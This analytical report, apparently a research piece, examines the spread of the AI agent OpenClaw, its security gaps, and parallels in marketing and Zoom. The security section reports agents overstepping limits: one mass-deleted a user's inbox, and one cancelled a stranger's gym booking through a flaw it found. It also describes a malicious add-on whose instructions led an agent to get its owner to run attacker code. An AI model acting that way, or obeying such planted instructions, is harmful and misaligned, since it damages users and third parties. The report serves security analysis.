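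A star takes one click, doesn't require installing the program, and stays in the count after someone stops using it, so the total could keep rising while use fell. The count also served as publicity, because Steinberger put a chart of its growth on the project's front page, where visitors saw how many others had starred it.

Installations are harder to count. *Agents Unleashed* mentions millions within a few days of the January surge, but that would be about as many installations as the website had visitors. Downloads overstate the number of users because people download a program again when they update it. OpenClaw's developers published 106 releases in 230 days, so one person who installed every release would account for 106 downloads.

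Li and colleagues report more than 3 million monthly active users in April 2026, a figure taken from statistics pages by Gradually.ai and OpenClawVPS. Those pages draw on GitHub, web traffic estimates, the add-on marketplace, download records, OpenRouter and security reports, none of which measures monthly users. OpenClaw runs on its users' own machines, so no company has a list of logins to count. The same paper reports 2 million add-on installations in total. If both numbers are right, at least a third of active users had never installed an add-on. The estimate of 30 million website visitors a month doesn't measure use either, since many visitors read about a program and leave.

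Li and colleagues contrast this popularity with OpenClaw's "zero Fortune 500 customers", meaning that none of the 500 largest American companies was a customer. LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, had about 30,000 stars, but 400 companies used it, including Cisco, Uber and JPMorgan Chase. Li and colleagues conclude that stars are associated with accessibility and viral appeal and are a poor guide to whether businesses trust a product. Businesses want central control of accounts and a record of what an agent has done, and OpenClaw offered neither.

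The conclusion is plausible, but the zero is weak evidence for it. It rests on the same two statistics pages, a chart of stars and OpenClaw's GitHub page. Some of LangGraph's figures come from the company that makes it. OpenClaw is also free, so firms can use it without becoming anyone's customer, and employees can install it without telling their employer. By May 2026 Microsoft was testing its own desktop software based on OpenClaw.

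### Which causes the timing can separate

At least five things could have driven the growth, and each left some trace:

| Possible driver | Evidence that it was present | When |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Heavy use of paid models; people buying computers for their agents | From January |
| Lower installation effort | Control through messaging apps; paid installers; one-click versions | November, then March |
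| Social proof | Star chart on the front page; footage of queues | January, then March |
| Promotion | AI.com advert; company events | February, then March |
| Subsidy | Longgang and Wuxi grants | March |

OpenClaw had three-quarters of its 24 March star count by 3 March, before Tencent's event, so the Chinese queues and grants can't have caused that part of its growth. Steinberger's move to OpenAI didn't set off a visible surge. In the ten days after it, OpenClaw gained stars at a fraction of its pace at the start of the month.

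The events of the last week of January are much harder to separate, because the Hacker News post, two name changes, the launch of Moltbook and a reworked program all came within days of one another. The same is true of March, when the company events, the footage, the one-click products and the grants overlapped.

OpenClaw gained about 3,800 GitHub stars a day in the week before 3 March and about 4,000 a day in the three weeks after it. That is a small increase for a period that included the installation events in Shenzhen and Beijing. But people without technical training seldom have GitHub accounts, so a wave of adoption among them could have little effect on the star count.

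Li and colleagues also use web traffic as evidence of a Chinese wave. They report that visits from China grew by 1,436% in a month, which they date to March. Over the same month, visits grew by 1,259% from Canada and 992% from Germany, neither of which had Tencent's installation queues. If the figures are for March, China grew only slightly faster than Canada. Such large increases in several countries at once look more like growth from January to February, which would be before the queues. In either case, the figures can't show what the installation events achieved.

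The slowdown also has several possible causes. Growth fell sharply around 24 March, when an update broke many add-ons, including the one that connected the program to WeChat. Anthropic changed its subscriptions eleven days later, and reports of security problems were spreading. The program may also have been running out of new people to reach, which Bass's model would predict even without these events.

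Growth came in two waves, and Li and colleagues infer from this that each wave created the conditions for the next. But the dates fit equally well with two separate waves among different people.

### How much usefulness explains

Most of OpenClaw's growth may well have come from its usefulness. Agents had existed for years, but setting one up meant writing code. OpenClaw made them available to "anyone who could type a WhatsApp message", as United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* puts it. Zhong similarly argues that much of what the program does was technically possible in 2025, but the barrier to entry was too high. If many people already wanted such a tool, one post on Hacker News would be enough to set off a surge by telling them it existed.

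People also spent money and effort on OpenClaw. Starring it on GitHub is free, but Mac Minis cost money, and so do the trillions of tokens that users process each week. Vincent Koc, the chief architect at the OpenClaw Foundation, told GitHub that a good proportion of the accepted changes from first-time contributors came from people who weren't developers and had a specific problem to solve. These contributors were probably using the tool themselves. More than 50 projects derived from or inspired by OpenClaw appeared within three months, and their builders evidently expected demand to last.

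On this view, social contagion mattered mostly because it helped people discover something they would have wanted anyway. Hiding star counts or cancelling events would have delayed adoption without preventing much of it.

Usefulness doesn't easily explain when the surge happened, because people could already send commands by WhatsApp in December, but few did. The January rework may have made the program more useful, but publicity arrived in the same week. The evidence of commitment also comes from the heaviest users. The contributor numbers are also hard to interpret, because some people used automated software to submit hundreds of changes each.

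Most people at Tencent's event couldn't have judged in advance whether the program would help them. They had seen a video and a crowd, and a volunteer did the difficult part for them. 凤凰网 reports that casual users left once the novelty had gone, as one would expect if publicity and free help had persuaded many people to try something that didn't suit them. Usefulness probably explains most of the lasting use and much of the growth among programmers, but considerably less of the March rush.

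If a useful program spreads only when people hear about it from others, removing either the usefulness or the word of mouth would prevent most of the growth. The percentages of growth attributed to each cause therefore need not add up to 100.

Records of how many people kept using OpenClaw would help more than counts of installations. Tencent could check what share of the 500 copies from its event were still in use a month later, at least among those running on its own servers, and compare it with the share for copies that other customers set up without help in the same week. A much lower share for the event would suggest that the crowd and the volunteers brought in people who had little use for an agent. Tencent could also count the copies that were still running but had received no messages for weeks.

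## How far OpenClaw's security lagged behind its spread

OpenClaw's protections changed from week to week in early 2026. Its safeguard lag was the time the developers took to build a protection plus the time users took to get it running. The developers fixed at least three-quarters of the flaws they disclosed, but many users kept running old versions. In April the developers also switched off an important protection that had been on by default.

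### What OpenClaw allowed by default

OpenClaw added at least one protection before it became widely used. In the notes for an early January release, *clawdbot 2026.1.8* (2026), it said that incoming direct messages were now locked by default and urged users to update as soon as possible. Before that release, a stranger who could message someone's agent may have been able to give it instructions.

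Another default governed the commands an agent runs directly on its user's computer. A code change titled *fix: default exec security to allowlist* required the agent to ask before running any command not on an approved list. On 3 March the developers also cut back the tools an agent could use unless its owner allowed more. CoClaw's *When OpenClaw Learned to Say 'No'* (2026), an article on a community site, described this as turning an agent into a chatbot.

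But a month later, on 2 April, the developers turned off approval prompts by default for commands run on the user's machine, according to OpenClaw's release notes. The project calls this setting "YOLO mode" (from "you only live once"). In the same week, a test release began blocking add-ons if a scan found critically dangerous code.

| Date in 2026 | GitHub stars | What happened to security |
|---|---|---|
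| Early January | Few | Incoming direct messages locked by default |
| February | About 60,000, rising past 224,000 | More than 200 security advisories |
| 3 March | 251,000 | Fewer tools available by default |
| 31 March | Over 335,000 | Add-ons with critically dangerous code blocked by default |
| 2 April | Over 335,000 | Approval prompts off by default |
| End of August | 388,000 | Version 2.0 adds tighter approvals, but leaves prompts off |

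The April change was deliberate. OpenClaw's documentation calls the absence of prompts "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself". The developers assume that each copy has one owner, who trusts it. They concede in OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* that running everything without asking is too blunt for everyday use, and offer an optional mode in which a second model reviews unfamiliar commands. They kept the default to preserve the owner's choice.

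That is a reasonable position for a programmer who runs an agent on a spare machine. It is much less reasonable for the people at Tencent's event, since most were unlikely to change a setting they had never heard of. The April release changed a default, so people who updated to get security patches probably also lost the prompts, unless they had chosen their own setting.

It is unclear how users answered the prompts while they had them. A claim attributed to Microsoft holds that most users choose "allow always", which permanently approves a command, but Microsoft's guide to running OpenClaw contains no such figure, so the claim can't be relied on. The closest solid figure is for another agent, Claude Code, and a weaker form of consent. Anthropic found that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*.

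Version 2.0 gave more control to owners who wanted it. The security notes in OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* (2026) explain that an approval now applies only to the exact command, session and person that received it, and that owners can set each session to read-only, guarded, workspace or full access. By default, the control panel accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, and it refuses wider access without a working login, according to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*.

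According to the same documentation, two protections remain off, so commands still run without prompts and outside a sandbox, a sealed-off area that would keep them away from the rest of the computer. The new store for passwords and keys doesn't encrypt them on disk, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), an AI-generated summary of an article in The Register. SiliconANGLE's *OpenClaw just gave everyone version 2.0 and it comes with major updates* (2026) notes that users still have to secure their own installations against the open internet.

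OpenClaw had 86% of its August star total by 24 March, five months before version 2.0, so most of the interest in the program came before the security improvements. The new session controls also aren't retroactive, so an existing session with no permission mode keeps its old settings after the update.

### Hundreds of flaws in a few months

A security advisory is a public notice that describes a flaw and the versions it affects. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classified the 470 advisories filed against the program between 31 January and 15 April. A coordinated audit accounted for 73 in the first 17 days, about four a day. Another 150 came in the last 12 days of February, or 12 to 13 a day, while the developers were still merging patches from the first wave. The remaining 247 came by 15 April, at about five a day.

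The number of security advisories for OpenClaw depends on how they are counted. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) found 602 in GitHub's own records up to 15 May, whereas the public trackers that Li and colleagues cite list just over 100.

Researchers traced the code changes that fixed the flaws described in 472 of the 602 advisories, and the developers may have fixed some of the others without leaving a traceable record. But a fix protects only users who install it, and attackers can use an advisory to learn what to look for in copies that haven't been updated. A new release came out about every two days, so keeping up would have been hard for people who had needed a volunteer to install the program.

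Thirteen of the advisories came from the same mistake. An owner could list the people allowed to give the agent orders through a messaging app, but the program checked names that senders could change. On Nextcloud Talk, a chat service, anyone could rename themselves "alice" and pass for the Alice on the list. On Telegram, if Alice gave up her username, whoever claimed it next inherited her access. The developers had considered matching by name a feature, and the project's automated tests checked that it worked. Because their fix for Telegram would otherwise have locked out legitimate users, it included a tool that converts the usernames in existing settings to permanent account numbers.

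Users who turned on approval prompts could not fully rely on them. On 17 July, INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, published *CVE-2026-62228* (2026), which describes a high-severity flaw that let less trusted users get past the approval system. The flaw affected every version before 2026.6.5.

The total of 470 advisories, however, is a poor measure of how OpenClaw's security compares with that of other agents. Suwansathit and colleagues point out that its fame attracted researchers before it had a mature process for handling their reports. A less popular agent with the same mistakes would have fewer advisories because fewer people would be looking for them. Many advisories also share a cause. The system that approves commands had 77, largely because it tried to recognise dangerous commands from their text, and researchers kept finding new ways to write the same command.

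But scrutiny doesn't create flaws, and the total leaves out some risks. OpenClaw's documentation lists behaviors that are "Not vulnerabilities by design" and common reports that the project closes without action, so the total doesn't include the default of running commands without prompts. The severity of the flaws is harder to attribute to publicity than their number. The gateway, which connects all the other components, had seven critical flaws and 47 of high severity.

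*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports that 113 of 205 attacks (55%) succeeded against QClaw, Tencent's one-click version of OpenClaw. The successes included 86% of attempts to obtain passwords and keys and 80% of attempts to send data out. The overall rate depends on which attacks the testers chose, so it isn't the chance that a real attack would succeed, but it does show that QClaw's easier installation did not come with strong protection.

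### Counting the copies that strangers could reach

A scanner finds exposed instances by contacting addresses across the internet and recording those that respond like OpenClaw's control panel, the page where an owner manages the agent. It can usually determine from an instance's version and settings whether it is exploitable, without breaking in.

SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) describes a count published on 9 February by SecurityScorecard, which rates companies' security. SecurityScorecard found OpenClaw control panels at 28,663 addresses in 76 countries. At 12,812 of them, a known flaw would have let a stranger run commands on the machine. Patches already existed for several of the serious flaws, but only a minority of the exposed copies were running the latest release.

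SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports more than 40,000 exposed instances in the first 24 hours of scanning, though one address can host several instances. Jeremy Turner, who leads the company's threat research, said that the first scan for a flaw normally finds the most exposure, which then declines. With OpenClaw, exposure grew because new users kept arriving, as in the Bass example with an optional safeguard.

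Later counts run from 135,000 to the roughly 500,000 that Li and colleagues give. Part of the increase must be real growth, since OpenClaw went on gaining users after February. Counting methods can account for much of the rest. A running total includes copies that have since shut down, while a snapshot doesn't, and a cloud server that changes address may appear twice. Some counts may also include any copy that answers, even if it then asks for a password. The estimates of exploitable copies differ far less:

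| Count | Exposed | Exploitable |
|---|---|---|
| SiliconANGLE, 9 February | 28,663 addresses | 12,812 |
| SecurityScorecard, same week | More than 40,000 instances | About 14,000 (35.4%) |
| Li and colleagues, later in 2026 | About 500,000 instances | More than 15,000 |

Li and colleagues take their figures of 500,000 exposed copies and 15,000 exploitable ones from two outside sources, and the 15,000 may be older. The number of exposed copies may therefore not have risen 17-fold while the number of exploitable ones barely moved. If it did, that would be encouraging, because nearly all the new copies would have been patched or locked. The early figures also conflict. SiliconANGLE gives the exploitable share as 63%, but 12,812 exploitable copies out of 28,663 exposed is only 45%.

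The sources also disagree about why so many copies were exposed. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenClaw's control panel was open to all networks unless the owner restricted it. OpenClaw's current documentation describes the opposite default, but it was written after version 2.0, so it doesn't establish what the default was in February. Many exposed copies were on the servers of large cloud and hosting companies, which suggests that people were reusing the same insecure setup. If so, a few hosting companies could have prevented much of the exposure by changing their installation templates.

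Exposure counts miss a large part of the risk, because an agent on a home laptop may be invisible to scanners and still obey instructions hidden in an email. The counts also don't measure attacks. SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed copies, about 2%, to earlier breaches, but those breaches may have happened before anyone installed OpenClaw on the machine, or when the cloud address belonged to another customer.

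### Malicious add-ons

The first audit of ClawHub, OpenClaw's add-on marketplace, found 341 malicious add-ons among 2,857, or 12%. In an advisory, the security company Conscia reported that later scans had found more than 800, about 20% of the marketplace, and described ClawHub's vetting as minimal.

These figures imply that ClawHub had grown to about 4,000 add-ons. If the first audit caught everything, about 40% of the 1,100 or so added since would have to be malicious. Attackers may have uploaded many malicious add-ons in that time, but it seems at least as likely that the later scans caught add-ons the first audit missed, or counted more kinds of behaviour as malicious. The totals don't show how many people installed the add-ons.

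An add-on called yahoofinance, which Suwansathit and colleagues analyzed, shows why approval settings offer limited protection. An OpenClaw add-on is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with programs attached, and the agent trusts those instructions as much as its owner's. This one promised stock prices and listed a helper program called "openclawcli" as a requirement. The agent passed the request on, and the owner, trusting the agent, downloaded the helper and ran it. On a Mac, the installation command fetched a second script from the attacker's server, and the attacker then had control of the computer. Requiring approval for the agent's commands would not have helped, because the agent itself had not run any dangerous commands.

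The add-on folder contained directions for getting a harmful program but not the program itself, so scanners that look for malicious code missed it. OpenClaw also installed add-ons without checking a digital signature, so it couldn't confirm that a file was the one its author had published. Blocking add-ons with dangerous code at the end of March was worthwhile, but scanning only the code would probably have missed this add-on.

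### Whether warnings changed anything

Expert warnings came quickly. On 19 February, Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) advised against running the program on an ordinary personal or work computer. It recommended that anyone who had to test OpenClaw use a separate machine with dedicated accounts and no sensitive data, and be ready to wipe the machine and start again. DigitalToday reported that an internal Microsoft memo also advised staff against treating OpenClaw as a general consumer product.

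Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had likened OpenClaw's security risk to "a virus", but by 1 May more than 3,000 Microsoft employees a day were testing a desktop program based on it, up from 100 a week earlier, according to GeekWire. Microsoft then released Scout, an agent that uses OpenClaw's code but treats its own environment as untrusted and takes software only from a supply chain the company has checked. This better-protected substitute is the best-documented response to a warning, but it is an unusual case because few employers can build their own version, and Microsoft sells Scout.

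In March the Chinese authorities moved to limit OpenClaw at state bodies and banks. Growth in GitHub stars is weak evidence of whether the limits worked, since few bank clerks are likely to star a programming project. The growth didn't slow at once, and the sharp slowdown after 24 March had several other possible causes.

Some employees ran OpenClaw at work anyway. Conscia cites records from the security company Bitdefender that show it on company computers, but not whether those companies had banned it. An employer could measure the effect of a ban fairly easily with the searches in Microsoft's guide, which list every company machine running OpenClaw. A bank could run them before and after a ban and compare the results with those of a bank without one.

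Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, published advice on trying OpenClaw safely instead of banning it. The advice drew on the experience of government agencies and of companies including Grab and Tencent. It recommended limiting what an agent can access, keeping people in charge of it and monitoring it continuously. It is unknown whether users in Singapore followed this advice more often than users elsewhere followed warnings.

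### Harm that happened and harm that could

The best-documented harms involved no attacker. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that an OpenClaw agent mass-deleted the inbox of a safety director at Meta, who had far more expertise than most users. Zheng and colleagues had warned about this kind of accident. In August, Willison (2026) quoted an agent that had discovered an Australian gym's booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. The agent tested this on a stranger at the top of the waiting list, and the cancellation went through. Its user moved up a place because a stranger who hadn't chosen to use an agent had lost theirs.

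Attackers published malicious add-ons, including yahoofinance, which contained working directions for taking over a computer, but the number of victims is unknown. The flaws in exposed copies of OpenClaw would have allowed a much larger attack. Turner predicted that someone would try to assemble those copies into a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that attackers control as a group, and thought this was "pretty safe to say".

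The small number of reported victims is only mildly reassuring. An agent acts with its owner's permission and accounts, so an email it forwards for an attacker can look the same as one it forwards for its owner. SecurityScorecard expects this to delay the discovery of attacks, and owners who stopped using an agent months ago are especially unlikely to notice an attack.

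## What marketing and demonstration events do in other markets

We can't tell from OpenClaw's growth how much Tencent's installation event added to it. Researchers have measured the effects of promotion more carefully for seeds, medicines and other software by comparing people who encountered a promotion with similar people who did not.

### A randomised trial of farmer field days

The clearest evidence comes from rice farming. In *Farmer Field Days and Demonstrator Selection for Increasing Technology Adoption*, Emerick and Dar (2021) tried to spread Swarna-Sub1 rice in 100 flood-prone villages in the Indian state of Odisha. This variety can survive up to two weeks under water and otherwise closely resembles Swarna, which 74% of the farmers they surveyed already grew. In May 2014 they gave each village 25 kilograms of seed, which usually went to six to eight farmers.

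That November, shortly before the harvest, a local charity held field days in 50 of the villages, chosen at random. Each lasted about two hours. The charity's staff explained the seed's benefits and how to grow it, farmers who had tried it described their experience, and where possible the group went to look at the crop. On average 41 farmers came, about 59% of a village's rice-growing households.

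The following May, sales staff visited about 15 households in every village and offered them the seed at close to the market price. In villages that had held a field day, 42% bought it, compared with 30% in villages that had not. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 21 percentage points.

Almost 80% of farmers in villages without a field day had already heard of the seed, so the field days did more than announce it. Among farmers who had received free seed the year before, 30% grew it again in villages with a field day, compared with 18% in villages without one. An event can therefore improve retention as well as initial use. Emerick and Dar think the field days worked by providing extra information or an endorsement, perhaps from the charity or from other farmers. It made no clear difference whether a local politician or a village meeting had chosen the first farmers to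 try the seed.

Farmers who didn't attend their village's field day bought the seed at almost the same rate as farmers in villages without one. Attendance wasn't random, but this suggests that the field day mainly influenced the people who attended. Unlike a field day, an installation event in a large city could produce viral videos, so it could influence more people who weren't there.

Each field day cost the charity about $200 and won roughly eight extra buyers in an average village, or about $24 a buyer. In Malawi, however, field days had no effect on farmers' use of techniques for improving soil fertility. In Kenya, the estimated effects on the use of soil treatments were large but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Emerick and Dar suggest that one seed is easier to learn about in an afternoon than a complex set of practices. Installing an agent is more like planting the seed, while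 running it safely is more like the set of practices, so an installation event could spread the agent much more successfully than it spreads careful use, unless the volunteers apply the safe settings themselves.

### Hackathons

The closest parallel in software is the hackathon, an event where programmers build something in a short time. Companies sponsor hackathons partly to attract programmers to their own platforms, the software that other people's programs build on. *Hatching the Platform Ecosystem* (Pan Fang, Wu and Clough, 2019) followed 1,302 programmers and 167 hackathons, sponsored by 29 platforms, from 2012 to 2017. After a programmer attended a hackathon sponsored by a platform, the yearly chance that they would start using that platform rose by 20.6 percentage points.

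Programmers choose which hackathons to attend, and someone who already plans to use a company's platform has a good reason to go to an event it sponsors. Following the same people over time reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, so the real effect is probably smaller than the measured one.

The researchers also found signs of social contagion among attendees, beyond the effect of the sponsors' prizes. But they had no data on how much coaching the sponsors' staff gave, so some of the apparent contagion could be the result of staff helping beginners use the platform, much as Tencent's volunteers did with OpenClaw.

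In *tech companies should sponsor hackathons*, an article from Rice University's business school, Pan Fang suggests that a company like OpenAI could use in-person events to build momentum for its products. The study supports this advice if the aim is adoption, but the researchers did not measure whether programmers used the platforms securely.

### How marketing can look like contagion

In the 1950s, the sociologists James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel studied how 125 doctors in four Illinois towns adopted tetracycline, a new antibiotic. They asked the doctors which colleagues they talked to and turned to for advice, and used prescription records to find out when each doctor first prescribed the drug. Their book, *Medical Innovation* (1966), made tetracycline a standard example of a product that spreads from colleague to colleague.

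*Medical Innovation Revisited* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 2001) reanalysed the data and added the drug companies' advertising, which earlier analyses had left out. Lederle, the first company to sell tetracycline, budgeted for 105 mailings to every doctor in the United States in the first year. It also advertised in most medical journals and sent sales representatives to doctors' offices.

Like the Microsoft study, the reanalysis modelled the chance of first use, in this case month by month. It measured advertising by counting pages in three journals and assuming that a quarter of the effect wore off each month, the rate that best fitted the data. When the model left out advertising, doctors whose contacts had all adopted the drug had two to three times the odds of adopting it as doctors whose contacts had not. When the model included advertising, this difference was no longer statistically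 significant under any of the four measures of contact, but Lederle's advertising was clearly associated with adoption.

Social contagion and marketing are easy to confuse as explanations because colleagues' use of the drug and advertising for it grew over the same months. A doctor who first prescribed tetracycline in the eighth month had more colleagues using it than a doctor who first prescribed it in the second, but had also seen many more advertisements.

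The result is better evidence against strong contagion than for the effect of advertising. The researchers didn't know which advertisements each doctor had seen, so they gave every doctor the same advertising figure in a given month. That figure would also reflect anything else that grew over the period, such as favourable articles in medical journals. But within any one month, doctors with more adopters around them were not significantly more likely to adopt, and advertising that reached everyone can't account for that.

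A weaker form of contagion may still have existed. Among 87 doctors who described how they adopted the drug, 52% named a sales representative as their first source of information and 10% named a colleague. As their last source before adopting it, 28% named a colleague and 5% a sales representative. Doctors may have learned about the drug through marketing and then been reassured by colleagues. Van den Bulte and Lilien acknowledge that their model can't separate these stages.

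Tetracycline also gave doctors little reason to consult each other. It was closely related to antibiotics they already prescribed, it had fewer side effects, and a doctor could quickly see whether a patient was getting better.

Studies of later drugs did find contagion. Iyengar et al. (2011), in *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion*, found it even after controlling for marketing, and found that its strength depended partly on how much the colleagues who had adopted the drug used it. *The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption*, a study of doctors in Manhattan, found that both sales contact and contagion affected adoption, and estimated the "social multiplier" of marketing at about 11%. On that estimate, marketing that directly persuaded 100 doctors would lead about 11 more to adopt through contagion. If agents spread in the same way,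 cancelling a promotion would prevent few installations beyond those the promotion would have caused directly. But a doctor's prescriptions are much less visible to other doctors than a queue or a star count is to the public, so the multiplier for agents could be larger.

### Promoting a product that does harm

The marketing of opioid painkillers is a more worrying comparison, because these drugs can cause addiction and fatal overdoses. *Association of Pharmaceutical Industry Marketing of Opioid Products With Mortality* (Hadland, Rivera-Aguirre and colleagues, 2019) used a public register in which American drug companies must report their payments to doctors, including meals and speaking fees. From August 2013 to December 2015, companies made 434,754 opioid-marketing payments, worth $39.7 million in total, to 67,507 doctors.

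The researchers compared marketing in each county with deaths there from prescription opioid overdoses a year later. They adjusted for age, sex, race, education, income, inequality, unemployment, poverty and whether the county was urban or rural. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much counties typically differ) in payments per person was associated with 18% more deaths. An increase of one standard deviation in the money spent was associated with 9% more.

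The average payment was about $91, and most marketing contacts involved inexpensive meals. If the link is causal, frequent small contacts may matter more than large payments. A rule limiting only large payments, such as New Jersey's cap of $10,000 a year per doctor, would then miss most of the problem.

There are good reasons to doubt that marketing caused all of these extra deaths. Companies may have sent more representatives to places where opioid prescriptions and deaths were already high. The one-year delay doesn't solve this problem, because a county with many deaths one year is likely to have many the next, and the researchers did not adjust for earlier death rates.

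They also estimated that the number of opioid prescriptions accounted for 3%, 11% or 26% of the link between marketing and deaths, depending on how they measured marketing. These shares should be higher if marketing caused deaths mainly by increasing the number of prescriptions. They may be low because other differences between counties explain much of the link, or because counting prescriptions misses changes in the strength and length of treatment.

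Studies of individual doctors make it more likely that marketing affects prescribing. Zezza and Bachhuber (2018), in *Payments from drug companies to physicians are associated with higher volume*, matched doctors who began receiving opioid payments with unpaid doctors in the same state and specialty who had similar opioid spending beforehand. They compared how the two groups' prescribing changed, which removes fixed differences between them. The paid doctors went on to prescribe more opioids, and more expensive ones. Sales representatives may still have picked out doctors whose prescribing was about to grow.

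*Bias amplification in the g-computation algorithm for time-varying treatments*, a study of 250,944 doctors, shows how much the answer depends on the comparison. It first estimated how much more paid doctors prescribed in 2018 than unpaid ones, then took into account whether they also received payments for other drugs:

| Years with opioid payments | Extra prescribing in 2018 | After adjusting for other drug payments |
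|---|---|---|
| 2016 only | 11.3% | 7.2% |
| 2017 only | 7.4% | 3.6% |
| Both | 16.0% | 13.5% |

Adjusting for one additional piece of information cut the estimates by between a sixth and a half. Adjusting for unrecorded factors, such as how many patients in pain each doctor saw, might reduce them further. Marketing probably increased opioid prescribing, but its effect on deaths is much less certain.

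### Buying popularity

Promoters of software can also buy popularity signals, such as GitHub stars. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) describes a search of GitHub's records from July 2019 to December 2024 that found about six million suspected fake stars. The search looked for accounts that starred a single project and then did almost nothing else, and for accounts that starred the same groups of projects within the same short periods. Of the suspected fake stars, 3.8 million belonged to apparent campaigns to promote 18,617 projects.

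These campaigns surged in 2024, and in July they involved about one in six of the projects that received at least 50 stars. GitHub had deleted 90% of the promoted projects by the time the researchers checked, and the projects' names suggest that most were malicious software posing as pirated programs, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. Among those that survived, AI projects were the largest group apart from spam and malware.

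Fake stars seem to have done little for the projects that bought them. A 1% increase in fake stars in one month went with 0.07% more real stars the next month, 0.03% more the month after, and slightly fewer from then on. A 1% increase in real stars went with a next-month gain about five times as large. He and colleagues caution that their model doesn't establish cause, since a careless developer might both buy stars and neglect the project.

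Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, avoided this problem by adding stars themselves. They chose 100 packages at random from 622 new packages of code written in the programming language Python. People they knew starred all 100, and 25 of these also received 50 purchased stars. This raised the typical package from no stars to between 20 and 65. Three months later, they could detect no effect on downloads. They also ran a script that raised other packages' typical download counts from about 20 to 100, again with no detectable effect.

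These results are reassuring about small-scale cheating, but they don't show that stars never matter. The purchases were too small to put a package on GitHub's list of trending projects, and few people may have visited the packages' pages. An attacker may need only one careless company to install a package, an effect too small for such an experiment to detect. OpenClaw's hundreds of thousands of stars were themselves news, and nobody has tested a signal of that size.

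### Information, effort and urgency

An event can raise adoption by giving people useful information, by making a product easier to get, or by making them feel that they must act now. Most of the evidence from events with a comparison group is about the first of these. At field days, farmers learned about a seed that yields as much as their usual one in ordinary years and more after a flood, so learning more made it more attractive. An accurate presentation about an agent would include reasons not to connect it to a mailbox. That might reduce adoption or lead people to adopt the agent with tighter settings, but none of these studies tested an event that explained a product's risks.

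An event can also seem informative while leaving out the risks. *A comparison of educational events for physicians and nurses in Australia* describes evidence from American lawsuits that opioid makers' educational campaigns greatly downplayed the danger of addiction. Purdue Pharma promoted its opioid OxyContin at more than 40 national conferences attended by over 5,000 health professionals.

The installation events at Tencent and Baidu mainly made agents easier to install. The Indian trial gives a hint of how much that kind of help can matter. Of the households that sales staff visited, 36% bought the seed, while 14% of all households in the villages grew it that season. Few farmers otherwise knew where to get it. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one counts buyers and the other growers, but the gap is large. If help with installation matters as much for agents, these events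 may have led a larger share of attendees to adopt than the field days did.

None of the studies isolated the effect of urgency, so it is only a guess that numbered tickets, limited places and warnings about falling behind push people to decide before they have thought about the risks.

Users can judge an agent's usefulness by trying it, as farmers can with a seed. Opioids are a closer match for the security problem with agents, because the harm comes later, often out of the prescriber's sight, and falls on someone else. But patients need a doctor's prescription to get opioids legally, and drug companies must report what they pay doctors. Anyone can install a free agent, and its promoters have no comparable duty to report their spending, so a study like Hadland and colleagues' would be much harder to do for agents.

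The organiser of an installation event could produce better evidence with fairly little effort. When more people apply than it can help, it could choose among them by lottery and later compare how many of those chosen and not chosen were using an agent. It could also give a random half of the people it helps a five-minute demonstration of a prompt injection, then check a month later which permissions each half had left switched on.

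## Zoom and connected cameras, which spread before they were secured

How long a product's users stay unprotected depends largely on who can change the product once people have it. Zoom, a video-calling service, exposed millions of new users to intruders in 2020, and the company changed its default settings within weeks. Attackers used internet-connected cameras and recorders to knock major websites offline in 2016, but the first law against the factory passwords that made this possible took effect more than three years later.

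### Zoom in 2020

At the end of December 2019, Zoom had at most about 10 million meeting participants a day. By March 2020 it had more than 200 million, according to a letter from Zoom's chief executive, Eric Yuan, and in April it reported 300 million. The company first called the 300 million "users" and then withdrew the word. SiliconANGLE's *Zoom retracts claim of 300M daily active users* (2020) explains that someone who joins five meetings in a day can count five times. If the average person went from one meeting a day to three, a 30-fold rise in participants would mean only a tenfold rise in people.

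Covid lockdowns explain why people suddenly needed video calls, but not why so many chose Zoom over Skype and Webex, which were older. Fortune reported that "to Zoom" quickly became a verb, which suggests that social proof played a part. But Zoom's free version also allowed 100 people in a meeting, compared with four for Microsoft Teams', and more than 90,000 schools in 20 countries accepted Zoom's offer of help.

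The person who sets up a meeting chooses the service for everyone in it. When a teacher picks Zoom, 30 pupils join because they have to, without inferring anything about its quality. This form of social contagion doesn't depend on social proof, so hiding popularity signals would not affect it. Comparing places that locked down on different dates could show how much lockdowns increased video calling overall. Changes in Zoom's share of those calls would then reflect its features, its reputation and the choices of hosts.

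Yuan wrote that Zoom had built its product mainly for large organisations whose IT staff could choose suitable security settings. Now teachers and families had to choose them. Intruders began joining meetings to shout abuse or show offensive images, a practice that became known as zoombombing. In *A First Look at Zoombombing* (2020), Ling, Balcı and colleagues searched the message board 4chan and a 1% sample of tweets for posts inviting others to disrupt meetings. They found 123 4chan threads and 95 tweets from January to July 2020, almost all posted after lockdowns began. Most targeted online lessons.

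Other problems predated the boom. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption since at least 2016. Such encryption lets only a meeting's participants read its content, but Zoom held keys that could have given it access. The FTC also alleged that Zoom had left some recordings unencrypted on its servers for up to 60 days. The agency said a July 2018 update for Macs secretly installed a program that bypassed a browser warning, stayed after users deleted Zoom, and could reinstall the app. Apple removed the program a year later through an automatic update.

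Zoom's response in 2020 was quick:

| Date in 2020 | What Zoom did |
|---|---|
| 1 April | Stopped work on new features for 90 days and moved all its engineers to safety and privacy |
| 5 April | Began switching on passwords and waiting rooms by default |
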